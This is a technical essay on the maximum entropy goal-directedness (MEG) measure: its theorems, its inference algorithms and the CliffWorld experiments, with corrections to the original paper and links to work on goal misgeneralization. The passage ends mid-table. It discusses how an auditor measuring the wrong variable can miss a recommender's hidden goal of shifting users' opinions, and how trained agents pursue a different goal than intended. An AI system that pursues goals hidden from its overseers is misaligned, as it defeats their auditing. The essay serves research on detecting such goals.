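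A simpler example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take each action in exactly one state. Any reward that makes both policies optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action in both states. Suppose an agent picks its first action at random, remembers it, and takes the other action in the second state. If each step has its own utility, the agent's MEG is 0, because it takes each action half the time in each state. With a utility function over the pair of actions, its MEG is 0.69. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) mentions that constructing a different state can resolve one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples. The same fix works here, because if the second state records the first action, a per-step utility can reward taking the other action.

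Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly all settings some of the sets had no suitable reward. Sets were less likely to have one the more their policies differed from one another. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that several reward signals used together can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. The limitation therefore comes partly from using a single number as the reward at each step.

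These results are about sets of policies, while MEG scores one policy at a time. It is easy to find a reward that makes a single deterministic policy optimal if the reward can depend on the action. The only limitation in Abel and colleagues' framework is that no reward can make the policy better than one that differs from it only in states the agent never reaches. Those states don't affect MEG.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied a setting closer to MEG's, where agents value entropy as soft-optimal agents do. They characterised all the reward functions that lead to a given policy in a given environment, and there is generally more than one. The best-scoring utility function may therefore not be the system's goal, even when it predicts the system perfectly. They also showed that the reward can be recovered up to a constant by observing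 the agent pursue it in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates.

### Penalising complicated goals

MacDermott and colleagues mention another remedy in a footnote, which is to allow any utility function but penalise more complex ones. They don't develop this idea, but an example shows how it might work.

A mouse lives in a maze with 100 junctions, each with two ways to go. It can recognise every junction, and it always turns the same way at a given junction. One possible utility function is a table of which way is good at each junction. Writing down the table takes one bit per junction, which is 100 bits, or 69 nats. The mouse's first trip past all the junctions provides 100 × 0.69 = 69 nats of evidence for this utility function over random choice, so subtracting the function's length from the evidence leaves zero. But if the mouse's turns always lead to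 cheese, the utility function "cheese is good" predicts them just as well and is much shorter, so most of the 69 nats remain.

Evidence grows with time but the penalty doesn't, so any habit would eventually count as a goal. After ten trips, the table has 693 nats of evidence and a penalty of still only 69. One could fix this by comparing the utility function with a plain list of the mouse's turns, which is about as long as the table and predicts equally well. The table then has no advantage over the list, whereas "cheese is good" has a large one. Bennett wanted a similar comparison between goals and other kinds of explanation.

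A complexity penalty and a restriction on T also exclude different goals. The mouse that always turns right would score highly despite the penalty, because a utility function that rewards right turns is very simple. Leaving the mouse's moves out of T excludes that goal completely. The penalty is partly arbitrary too, because the length of a description depends on the language. "Cheese is good", for example, is short only in a language that has a word for cheese.

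### Goals on the way to other goals

An agent that wants one thing usually has to bring about others first. MacDermott and colleagues proved a theorem about these intermediate goals, which they call pseudo-terminal because they look like things the agent wants for their own sake. Let D be the decisions, T the variables the agent might ultimately care about, and S some variables that separate the two, meaning that S blocks every path in the diagram along which D and T could be dependent (the technical term is d-separation). Then

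$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathbf T}(\mathbf D)\le\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathbf S}(\mathbf D).$$

To prove this, take any utility function $U_T$ over T, and define the utility of each value of S as the average utility of what follows from it:

$$U_S(s)=\sum_t P(t\mid s)\,U_T(t).$$

The agent's policy affects T only through D, and S blocks every path from D to T. So P(t | s) is the same for every policy, and $U_S$ is a fixed function. For any policy π,

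$$\mathbb E_\pi[U_T]=\sum_s P_\pi(s)\sum_t P(t\mid s)\,U_T(t)=\sum_s P_\pi(s)\,U_S(s)=\mathbb E_\pi[U_S].$$

The two utility functions therefore give every policy the same expected utility, so, as with a change of units, their maximum entropy policies are the same. Every maximum entropy policy for a utility function over T is thus also one for some utility function over S:

$$\Pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal U^{\mathbf T}}\subseteq\Pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal U^{\mathbf S}}.$$

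A maximum over a larger set can't be smaller, which proves the theorem. (The last line of MacDermott and colleagues' proof prints this inclusion the wrong way round, with the set for S inside the set for T, but the steps before it are correct.)

The two scores can be equal. If cheese raises the mouse's chance of surviving the winter from 50% to 90%, then $U_S$ is 0.9 for cheese and 0.5 for no cheese, and the 80% mouse scores 0.19 towards both cheese and survival. The scores can differ if the mouse has three moves, leading to cheddar, brie and nothing, and both cheeses feed it equally well. If it always takes the cheddar, it scores log 3 = 1.10 towards what it eats, but only log 3 − log 2 = 0.41 towards being fed, because being fed doesn't explain why it never takes the brie.

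MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow. For example, someone may want a reservoir to be full next week and be able to open or close a valve today. Today's decision can affect next week only by changing the state of the world tomorrow. Each possible state tomorrow can therefore be valued by the chance that it leads to a full reservoir, and the person will act today as if they valued tomorrow's states this way. An observer can therefore find evidence of the goal without waiting a week.

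The theorem requires tomorrow's state to include everything through which today's decision matters, so the water level alone might not be enough if the decision also uses up fuel for the pump. It also covers only decisions made before tomorrow. If the person can adjust the valve again on Wednesday, that later decision affects next week without going through tomorrow, so one has to treat it as a fixed part of the environment. In MacDermott and colleagues' own example, the mouse moves twice, and the state after both moves separates them from the final utility.

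The theorem also means that the score can't show that an agent cares about the distant result and not the intermediate one, because the score never falls as one moves from T back to S. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the goal of eating cheese could be part of the goal of staving off hunger. If eating separates the mouse's decisions from its hunger, hunger can score no higher than eating. The chain ends at the agent's own actions and observations, where the score measures only regularity, so a modeller who looks for the variable with the highest score will keep being led back to the behaviour itself.

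### When the best means depend on the circumstances

The theorem fails if S doesn't separate D from T, which commonly happens when the agent wants different intermediate results at different times. Suppose the weather is cold or warm with equal probability, and an agent sees which it is and turns a heater on or off. People are comfortable if the heater is on in cold weather and off in warm weather. The weather affects both the agent's decision and people's comfort, so separating the decision from comfort requires the weather as well as the heater setting.

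The table gives the scores in nats for several agents. They follow from the definitions but don't appear in the paper.

| Agent | Towards comfort | Towards the heater setting | Towards heater and weather together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always matches the weather | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Matches the weather 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always does the opposite | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always leaves the heater on | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

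The agent that always matches the weather is following the only optimal policy for comfort, so it scores log 2. It has the heater on half the time, as a random agent would, so assuming that it wants the heater on, or wants it off, doesn't help predict its choices. If the weather were cold 90% of the time, the same agent would usually have the heater on and would score 0.37 towards the heater setting, which is still less than its score for comfort.

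MacDermott and colleagues apply the same reasoning to systems that follow instructions. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a goal-conditional agent as one that takes a task as part of its input. The instruction plays the role of the weather. Suppose a robot is asked for one of ten blocks, chosen at random, and always fetches the right one. It fetches every block equally often, so it scores 0 when T contains only the block fetched. Adding the instruction to T raises the score to log 10 = 2.30. A modeller who left the instruction out would wrongly conclude that the robot has no goals.

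But including the instruction reintroduces trivial goals. In the table's last column, every agent that never varies its response gets the maximum score, including the one that makes everybody uncomfortable. A robot that always fetches the next block along from the one requested would also score 2.30 when T contains both the instruction and the block, because some utility function rewards exactly that. To distinguish this robot from the obedient one, the class of utility functions has to be narrowed to the goal of fetching the requested block. For this goal the obedient robot still scores 2.30, while the other scores log 10 − log 9 = 0.11, or −0.11 with the signed version of MEG. So T should include the instruction, but the score is informative only if the class of utility functions is narrower than the set of all functions of T.

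### Choosing the variables and their grain

Rajcic and Søgaard think that it is very difficult to distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it without precise definitions. For example, someone might be trying to win a tennis match or to win it by a certain margin, and a mouse might want any cheese at all or one particular piece.

MEG offers a partial answer. The mouse that always chooses cheddar scores 1.10 if T distinguishes the kinds of cheese, and 0.41 if T records only whether it got cheese. A mouse that always gets cheese, but chooses cheddar and brie equally often, scores 0.41 either way, because its best-fitting utility function is indifferent between the two. So if a finer description raises the score, the system's choices depend on the added detail. If the score stays the same, the coarser goal is enough. This test works only if the system had a choice. If the grid contains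 only cheddar, "wants cheese" and "wants cheddar" predict the same behaviour, so their scores can't distinguish them. A finer description also never lowers the score, so a small increase in an estimate from limited data might be only noise.

This answer works for the distinctions that the modeller thought to include. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI agents, considers it a strength that the measure attributes goals explicitly and relative to candidate objectives. But the measure can miss a goal outside those candidates. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score may be misleadingly low if a system is strongly directed towards a variable that nobody thought to measure. They recommend treating MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, so a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean that the system has no goals.

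The error can be large, as in the case of the content recommender. Suppose it can show four kinds of post, which users click on 1%, 2%, 2% and 3% of the time. One of the two kinds with a 2% rate also shifts users' political opinions, and the recommender always shows that kind. Choosing at random would also get clicks 2% of the time on average, so the recommender scores 0 towards clicks. Towards opinions it scores log 4 = 1.39, the highest score possible with four options. An auditor who measured only clicks would therefore miss the recommender's goal.

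## Computing MEG, and the CliffWorld experiments

Every score so far could be calculated with a short formula. A thirty-step walk across a windy grid is too long for such a formula, and searching for an unknown utility function takes many trials. MacDermott and colleagues wrote two algorithms for Markov decision processes, one for a known utility function and one for an unknown one, and tested them on CliffWorld, a small gridworld.

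### Finding the best rationality parameter

The known-utility algorithm starts with a guess for β and repeats four steps:

1. Work backwards from the end, by soft value iteration, to get the soft value of every action in every state at the current β.
2. Turn these values into the soft-optimal policy $\pi_\beta$.
3. Compute the gap between what the real agent earns and what this model agent earns, $g=\mathbb E_\pi[\mathcal U]-\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}[\mathcal U]$.
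4. Add αg to β, where α is a learning rate that sets the size of the step.

If the model agent $\pi_\beta$ gets less utility than the real agent, the algorithm raises β to make the model closer to optimal. If the model agent gets more, the algorithm lowers β. Once β settles, the algorithm returns the predictive accuracy of $\pi_\beta$ minus that of uniform guessing.

With the cheese worth ±1, a model mouse with parameter β earns tanh β on average. The 80% mouse earns 0.6. Starting from β = 0 with a learning rate of 1, the gap between the two averages is 0.6, so β becomes 0.6. The model mouse then earns 0.54, which leaves a gap of 0.06, and the next values of β are 0.66, 0.68 and 0.69, approaching the exact answer of log 2, or 0.693. The algorithm uses only the real mouse's expected utility, because the known-utility score depends on nothing else about the mouse.

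The score doesn't depend on the units of utility, but the algorithm's convergence does. Suppose the cheese is worth ±100 and the learning rate is still 1. The first gap is 60, so β jumps from 0 to 60, although the correct value is 0.007. The model mouse then never misses and earns 100, so β drops to 20, then to −20, then jumps to 140, and it keeps cycling. Rescaling the utilities before starting avoids the problem and doesn't change the score.

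### Why there is only one peak

Gradient ascent can get stuck on a minor peak if the function has several. Predictive accuracy has only one as β varies, because it is concave. MacDermott and colleagues state this without proof, but it follows from the soft value recursion. Let $W_t(s)=\beta V_t(s)$ be the soft value of a state multiplied by β. The recursion becomes

$$W_t(s)=\log\sum_d\exp\Big(\beta\,U_t(s)+\mathbb E\big[W_{t+1}(S_{t+1})\mid d,s\big]\Big),$$

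with W equal to zero after the last step, and the predictive accuracy derived earlier becomes

$$\beta\,\mathbb E_\pi[\mathcal U]-\mathbb E\big[W_1(S_1)\big].$$

At the last step, the expression inside the exponential is linear in β. The log-sum-exp function is convex and increases with each of its inputs, so its output is convex in β whenever its inputs are. Averaging convex functions and adding a linear term both preserve convexity. Working backwards, every $W_t$, including $W_1$, is therefore convex in β. Accuracy is a linear function of β minus a convex one, so it is concave.

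The gradient comes from the same recursion. The derivative of a log-sum-exp is the average of the derivatives of its inputs, weighted by the softmax probabilities, which here are the model agent's choice probabilities. Differentiating $W_1$ therefore gives the model agent's expected total utility, $\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}[\mathcal U]$. The gap g in the algorithm is the real agent's expected utility minus this value.

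The original recursion divides by β, so it is undefined at β = 0, where one has to set the uniform policy by hand. The version with W avoids this division and works for positive, zero and negative β.

If the real agent is optimal, the best β is infinite. The mouse that never misses earns 1, but tanh β is below 1 at every finite β, so β keeps rising, more and more slowly. After 100 steps with a learning rate of 1, β is about 3.0 and the score is 0.691, compared with a true score of 0.693. MacDermott and colleagues note that in such cases the algorithm converges to the exact value only in the limit. Stopping after finitely many steps therefore gives a score that is a little too low.

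### Searching for the utility function

The unknown-utility algorithm works with a class of utility functions $\mathcal U^\theta$ that vary smoothly with some parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Each round runs soft value iteration for the current θ and β, updates β as before, and also moves θ in the direction that improves the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues give that direction as

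$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal U^\theta\big]-\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal U^\theta\big].$$

If the utility function gives each state a fixed value $u_\theta(s)$, one can write this in terms of how often each agent visits each state:

$$\sum_s\big(N_\pi(s)-N_{\pi_\beta}(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\,u_\theta(s).$$

The rule raises the value of states the real agent visits more often than the model agent and lowers the value of states the real agent visits less often.

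The exact gradient is β times this expression. Utility enters the prediction only through the product of β and $\mathcal U^\theta$, so changing θ has no effect at β = 0 and a reversed effect when β is negative. Leaving out the factor therefore changes only the length of the step when β is positive, but reverses its direction when β is negative. Suppose the mouse's utility is θ if it gets the cheese and −θ if it doesn't, with θ = 1 and β = −0.5. The model mouse then avoids the cheese 73% of the time, while the real one gets it 80% of the time. Without the factor, the update increases θ, which makes the model mouse avoid the cheese even more because β is negative. The simultaneous update moves β in the right direction, so the search may recover, but the θ update works against it.

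The printed algorithm also has a slip in its last update, which sets θ to β + αg instead of θ + αg, where g is the gradient for θ. This would overwrite all the network's weights with numbers computed from β.

A separate β is not really necessary here if the class of functions contains every multiple of each of its members, because β can then stay at 1. A class of neural networks with an adjustable output layer can meet this condition, since each network can scale its own output. The open-source library `imitation`, whose algorithm MacDermott and colleagues adapted for their experiments, takes this approach. It has no rationality parameter, so the sign problem can't arise.

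### Why a neural network gives only a lower bound

Accuracy has a single peak as β varies, but it can have many as the weights of a neural network vary. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that the search may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. The search returns the score of one utility function in the class, and the unknown-utility MEG is the highest score in the class, so the result is a lower bound on MEG for the class. It is also a lower bound on MEG for the target variables on which the network's output depends.

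Gradient ascent can get stuck on a minor peak because the utility function is a neural network. The argument for concavity in β also applies to a table with a separate utility for every state, since each of these utilities enters the recursion linearly too, so gradient ascent on the table can't get stuck in this way. A table is impractical when there are billions of states, whereas a network can generalise from states it has seen to similar ones. CliffWorld has only 40 squares, so a table of 40 numbers would have been enough.

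Even a table may need infinitely large values to fit an agent that never makes a mistake, just as β goes to infinity when the utility function is known.

### The last action never counts

In the Markov decision processes that MacDermott and colleagues define, each utility $U_t$ depends only on the state $S_t$. The agent makes its last decision after it reaches the last state, so that decision affects no utility. Every option at the last step therefore has the same soft value, so every model policy with a finite β chooses uniformly there. The last decision adds nothing to the score, however regular the real agent's choice is.

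MEG therefore cannot reach its upper limit in these processes, because no policy can be uniquely best or worst if its last action makes no difference. For n decisions with four options each, the highest possible score is (n − 1) log 4. Describing the mouse this way takes two steps, a move towards or away from the cheese and then a second move that makes no difference. The nominal limit is 2 log 2 = 1.39, but the perfect mouse still scores 0.69. The imitation library follows the same convention, setting the value of every action at the last step to the reward of the current state.

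### What the algorithms need

Neither algorithm requires the modeller to specify a causal model, so, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, hidden common causes are not a concern. Both do require the ability to run different policies in the environment and measure the relevant variables. Observational data alone is not enough to compute MEG. A record of the real agent's behaviour is enough to estimate the utility that agent gets, but the gap g also depends on the utility the model agent would get, and the model agent may go where the real one never went. A log of taxi journeys, for example, doesn't show how long a trip would have taken on a road that no driver tried.

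The requirement is easy to meet for software in a simulator and hard for a wild animal or a recommender with live users. Even in a simulator, the imitation library's soft value iteration works only for a fixed number of steps and needs the complete table of probabilities for moving from any state to any other under any action. One can build this table by trying every action in every state many times, provided there are not too many states.

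The main obstacle is size, because each round of either algorithm sweeps over every state, action and successor state at every step. With 40 squares and four moves, the transition table has 6,400 entries, and MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop. If the states are instead the texts a language model could write with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 100 trillion states after three tokens.

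MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating soft values and expected utilities by sampling or by variational methods, which fit a simpler approximation. The result is only an approximate lower bound, because a policy computed from inaccurate soft values is not exactly a maximum entropy policy for any utility function in the class. It might predict the agent better than any true maximum entropy policy for that class.

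### The CliffWorld test

CliffWorld is a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is the top right corner, but the squares between them along the top row are a cliff. At each step, with probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square further up than its action would. The goal square is worth +10, cliff squares −10 and all others −1. For the unknown-utility scores, MacDermott and colleagues used a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units that maps each state to a utility.

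The paper doesn't report the length of an episode or the number of runs behind each average, and refers readers to the code for such settings. If the agent has four moves, the usual number on a grid, each decision that counts toward the score is worth at most log 4 = 1.39 nats. The highest reported score, 37.8, would then require at least 28 such decisions, and so an episode of at least 29 steps.

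imitation's *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows the method on a 4 by 7 version of the same world with 40 steps. (Another of the library's examples uses only 8, so there is no standard length.) The demonstrator collected an average reward of 325. A utility function that was linear in the agent's coordinates produced an imitator that earned only 116, while a network with one hidden layer of 256 units produced one that earned 325 and visited the squares almost exactly as often as the demonstrator did.

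The learned reward was nevertheless quite different from the true one. It gave the squares just below the top row almost the same value as the top row, because the wind would soon carry the agent up from there. This is not a problem for MEG, which only requires the utility function to predict the behaviour.

The library's demonstrator was a soft-optimal agent with β = 1, so a finite reward could reproduce its policy perfectly. In their second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used fully optimal policies, and the network's output would have to grow without limit to reproduce them perfectly.

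### Noisier policies

The first experiment measured the MEG of ε-greedy policies, with the fraction ε of random moves ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. The known utility function was CliffWorld's own reward. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the distance of an ε-greedy policy from uniform randomness at each decision, assuming four moves of which one is best.

| ε | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG | Distance from uniform, per decision |
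|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 | 0.01 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy gets noisier. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a nearly uniform policy does not look goal-directed towards any utility function over states. The known-utility result was almost guaranteed, because the score rises and falls with expected utility when the policy does better than chance, so the experiment tests whether the code works.

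The small scores at the bottom of the table are less regular, and the known-utility score rises again between ε = 0.8 and ε = 0.9. This may be because an agent with only a weak tendency to head for the goal moves along the cliff without reaching the end, and so gets less reward than a random agent that stays near the start. Because the score is unsigned, it also counts doing worse than chance as goal-directedness.

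The unknown-utility score barely changes from ε = 0.7 to ε = 0.9, although the policy's distance from uniform falls by a factor of eight. Between 0.1 and 0.7, the distance falls by a factor of nine and the score by a factor of about 260. The levelling off after such a steep fall looks more like the result of a search that stopped early than a property of the policies, although a utility function over squares can't capture everything about them. Their mistakes are equally likely in every direction, whereas an agent that prefers squares further to the right would move left less often than up or down.

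### Easier goals

In their second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues varied the size of the goal from one to four squares along the top row and the last column, and scored an optimal policy for each version.

| Squares in the goal | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

They take the known-utility scores to mean that an easier goal gives less evidence of deliberate optimisation, because more policies do well on it. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. Maps of where the agent spends its time show that it keeps to the same part of the goal even when there are four goal squares. A utility function that rewards only that part fits the behaviour just as well and is harder to satisfy, so it earns a higher score.

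A smaller grid that can be checked by hand shows the same effect. An agent starts in the top left corner of a 3 by 3 grid and makes four moves, each right or down. A move into a wall leaves it where it is, and it gets a reward of 1 for every move that ends in the goal. If the goal is the whole right-hand column, the agent should go right twice, after which any move keeps it in the goal. Four of the 16 possible sequences of moves are optimal, so an optimal agent scores log(16/4) = 1.39 for this goal. An agent that moves right all four times reaches the top right corner and stays there. For a utility function that rewards only that corner, this is the only optimal sequence, and the agent's score rises to log 16 = 2.77.

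The agent may not "want" the corner, because it had to stay somewhere in the column, and a program may always choose the same one of several equally good moves. Such a habit counts as a narrower goal under the unknown-utility score.

The known-utility score rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when the goal grows from three squares to four, although MacDermott and colleagues describe the trend as a decrease and don't comment on the rise. It need not be an error. In the 3 by 3 grid, if the goal is only the bottom right corner, six sequences of moves reach it in time, and an optimal agent scores log(16/6) = 0.98. Adding the square above it leaves the score unchanged, and adding the top right corner raises it to 1.39. The larger goal is easier to reach, but its nearest square can be reached in two moves only by going right twice, so an optimal agent no longer has a choice of first move. An optimal agent's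 score depends on how many ways there are to be exactly optimal, and a larger goal can reduce that number, which raises the score.

### Numbers that don't fit

With one goal square, the unknown-utility score is 34.3 and the known-utility score is 37.8. If the network can represent CliffWorld's reward, the unknown-utility score can't be lower by definition, because it is the maximum over a class that includes that reward. A network with 256 hidden units should be able to represent a reward over 40 squares, so the search must have fallen short of the maximum by at least 3.5 nats. A likely cause is that an optimal policy requires infinite rewards. The spread between runs is also about five times larger in this row than in the others.

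Averaging the runs increases the shortfall unnecessarily. Each run gives a lower bound, so the highest run is a better estimate than the mean. The known-utility score is also a lower bound, so it can be included when taking the maximum, which is at least 37.8 here.

A larger puzzle is how the two experiments fit together. An optimal policy with one goal square should be the ε = 0 case of the first experiment. Its known-utility score is 37.8, but the score at ε = 0.1 is only 2.4, while the unknown-utility score falls much less, from 34.3 to 26.1.

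A rough calculation suggests that the known-utility score should also have fallen by much less. For an agent already in the goal corner, ignoring the wind and future rewards, two of the four moves run into a wall and keep it there for +10, one takes it down to a square worth −1, and one takes it onto the cliff for −10. An optimal agent scores 0.69 per decision, and an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 scores 0.48, a loss of less than a third. Mistakes on the way to the goal would lower the score more, but they would have to be disastrous to remove 94% of it. The search for β may have stopped too soon, or the two experiments may have used different settings. MacDermott and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, and until it is explained, little should be concluded from the known-utility figures in the first table beyond their direction.

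### What two experiments in one small world can show

MacDermott and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. The results show only that the algorithms run and that the scores mostly move in the direction the theory predicts. The experimenters built every policy from a reward they had chosen, so there was no real doubt about what the agent was pursuing. A harder test would use agents whose goals are in dispute, such as ones trained on one reward and suspected of having learned another, and compare the scores with independent evidence. The experiments also don't show whether the lower bound stays useful when the state space is too large for exact soft value iteration.

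Nobody seems to have since published a computation of MEG beyond CliffWorld. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, a workshop paper by Xu and Rivera that appeared shortly after MEG, cites the difficulty of computing the most rigorous definitions of goal-directedness as part of its motivation.

Work on language models has turned to simpler measures. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which Everitt also worked on, compares an agent's performance with what its capabilities would allow. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites MEG as related work but uses other measures. It tests a language-model agent on grids with obstacles and reports the share of moves that were optimal, the entropy of the agent's choices and their divergence from the optimal policy. On larger and more cluttered grids,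 a smaller share of moves was optimal, and both entropy and divergence increased.

Grids of this kind are about the size that the known-utility algorithm can handle. The algorithm needs only the agent's average return and the consequences of each move, which have already been worked out because the optimal policy is available. Measuring MEG as well would show how much of the growing entropy comes from mistakes by an agent trying to reach the goal, which a lower β would predict, and how much the goal doesn't explain.

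## Dependence on the situations observed, and the case for interventions

In CliffWorld, MacDermott and colleagues scored each policy in the world they had built it for. MEG averages predictive accuracy over the situations an agent reaches by following its policy. A goal that predicts well in those situations gets a high score, even if it would predict badly elsewhere.

If the cheese is on the right 99% of the time, the mouse that always turns right without looking gets it 99% of the time. Its best match is therefore a cheese-seeker that succeeds 99% of the time whichever side the cheese is on. The cross-entropy is 0.056 nats, and the mouse scores 0.64 out of a possible 0.69. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the same mouse scores 0. A mouse that follows the cheese scores 0.69 in both settings.

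In the second setting, the cheese-seeking model that fits the first predicts the mouse's moves worse than uniform guessing. It gives half of the moves a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.01, so its average log probability is −2.31, compared with −0.69 for uniform guessing.

Even in the first setting there is some evidence that the mouse isn't after the cheese, because the goal of turning right predicts its behaviour perfectly and scores 0.69. The difference of 0.056 nats per trial adds up to 5.6 nats over a hundred trials, or odds of about 270 to 1. But more than four fifths of this evidence comes from trials where the cheese is on the left, and there is a 90% chance that ten trials include none of these. If the cheese is always on the right, the two goals give every policy the same expected utility, so their scores are equal no matter how many trials we observe.

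### Two policies that differ in one step

MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if they act differently at the start and so spend their time in different places. They give no numbers, but suppose a mouse goes through one of two doors and then plays ten rounds of the cheese game in the room behind it. Two mice follow the cheese perfectly in the left room and move at random in the right room, and differ only in which door they take.

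The mouse that goes left scores 10 × 0.693 = 6.93 towards cheese. Its choice of door adds nothing, because a perfect mouse could do as well in either room. The mouse that goes right scores 0. With a hundred rounds, the scores would be 69.3 and 0.

Forcing both mice through the left door gives each a score of 6.93, and forcing both through the right door gives each a score of 0. The original scores differed because each mouse revealed only part of its policy.

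### Trained agents that learned another goal

Some trained AI systems behave like the always-right mouse. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agents still played competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

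A second experiment used a maze in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. In a third experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not distinguished between reaching the line and reaching the yellow object.

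A little variation in training can make a large difference. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. The maze required more variation, as Langosco and colleagues' agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

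During the original training, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" predicted the same behaviour, so MEG could not have told them apart. Moving the coin makes the predictions differ, but a positive score for the coin goal would still not show that the agent is pursuing the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, found that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The study suggests that the small gap could come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so the trained agent's result may not reflect any skill at finding coins. MEG's baseline is random movement, which presumably gets much less far through a level. An agent that only runs to the right would therefore probably score well above zero for the coin goal, even with the coin moved. That score has to be compared with the score for reaching the right-hand end to show that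 the coin is not the agent's goal.

### The sense in which MEG is causal

One objection to MEG is that, although it is defined in a causal model, it doesn't measure whether a system would behave differently if its situation changed. For example, a rock might happen to be exactly the right size to seal a bottle, but it wouldn't change if the bottle's neck were wider. Kenton and colleagues give a similar example of a rock that blocks a pipe, which they call accidentally optimal.

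MEG can give such a rock the highest possible score. Suppose a modeller treats the rock's size as a decision with ten possible values, only one of which seals the bottle. The rock then scores log 10 = 2.30 towards keeping the water in. If the neck were wider, so that only the next size up sealed it, the same rock would score 0.11, for avoiding that goal. As with Dennett's lectern, the modeller can refuse to treat the size as a decision, but the definition doesn't require this.

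MEG does use causal information, as the umbrella example showed. The modeller replaces the mouse's own table, $P(D\mid S)$, with other tables and works out what each would achieve with the rest of the world held fixed. Addressing the rock objection requires the reverse experiment, which MEG never performs, of changing the rest of the world to see whether $P(D\mid S)$ changes with it.

### Changing the world and watching the policy

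Kenton and colleagues used the reverse experiment to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A journal version of their 2022 paper appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

To make the definition precise, they give every variable in a causal model a mechanism variable, which sets how that variable depends on its parents. In their example, a mouse on ice starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese, which the mouse can't see beforehand, is on the right with probability 0.9. The mechanism variables set the chance of slipping, the probability that the cheese is on each side, and the mouse's decision rule.

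Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and lets the mouse find out, a mouse that wants cheese will switch to going left. Its decision rule responds to the cheese's mechanism, so we draw an arrow from the mechanism to the rule. This gives a mechanised causal graph, which shows how the mechanisms depend on each other as well as how the ordinary variables do.

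The procedure finds these arrows by holding all variables but two fixed, changing one of the two and checking whether the other responds. It then has to work out what the mouse is after:

- If the experimenter breaks the link between the mouse's position and getting the cheese, the mouse no longer has any reason to care how slippery the ice is. Position therefore mattered only as a means.
- Getting the cheese leads to nothing else in the model, so there is no further link to break and the mouse still responds to the cheese's mechanism. This marks getting the cheese as the utility.
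- If the mouse's move no longer affects where it ends up, its response to the cheese's mechanism disappears too. The mouse was responding because of what its move would bring about, and this marks the move as a decision.

A mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 on MEG in this example, the maximum, because going right is the only optimal policy. Kenton and colleagues' test is to move the cheese, give the mouse time to learn, and see whether its behaviour changes. This mouse still goes right, so no arrow leads into its decision rule and it is not an agent. The rock fails the test for the same reason. The modeller can establish this by experiment and no longer has to judge whether the rock ever had another option.

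But the test is stricter than it looks. If the mouse that can see the cheese approaches it by a fixed reflex, moving the cheese from mostly right to mostly left changes where the mouse goes but not its rule, because "go to the side with the cheese" is the best rule either way. To test the rule, the experimenter has to make a different rule better, for instance by reversing the moves so that a step to the right lands the mouse on the left.

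The table gives the signed MEG towards cheese for three mice. The third can learn a new rule, and its scores are from after it has learned the rule. The scores follow from the definition and don't appear in either paper.

| Setting | Always goes right | Follows the cheese by reflex | Follows the cheese and can relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
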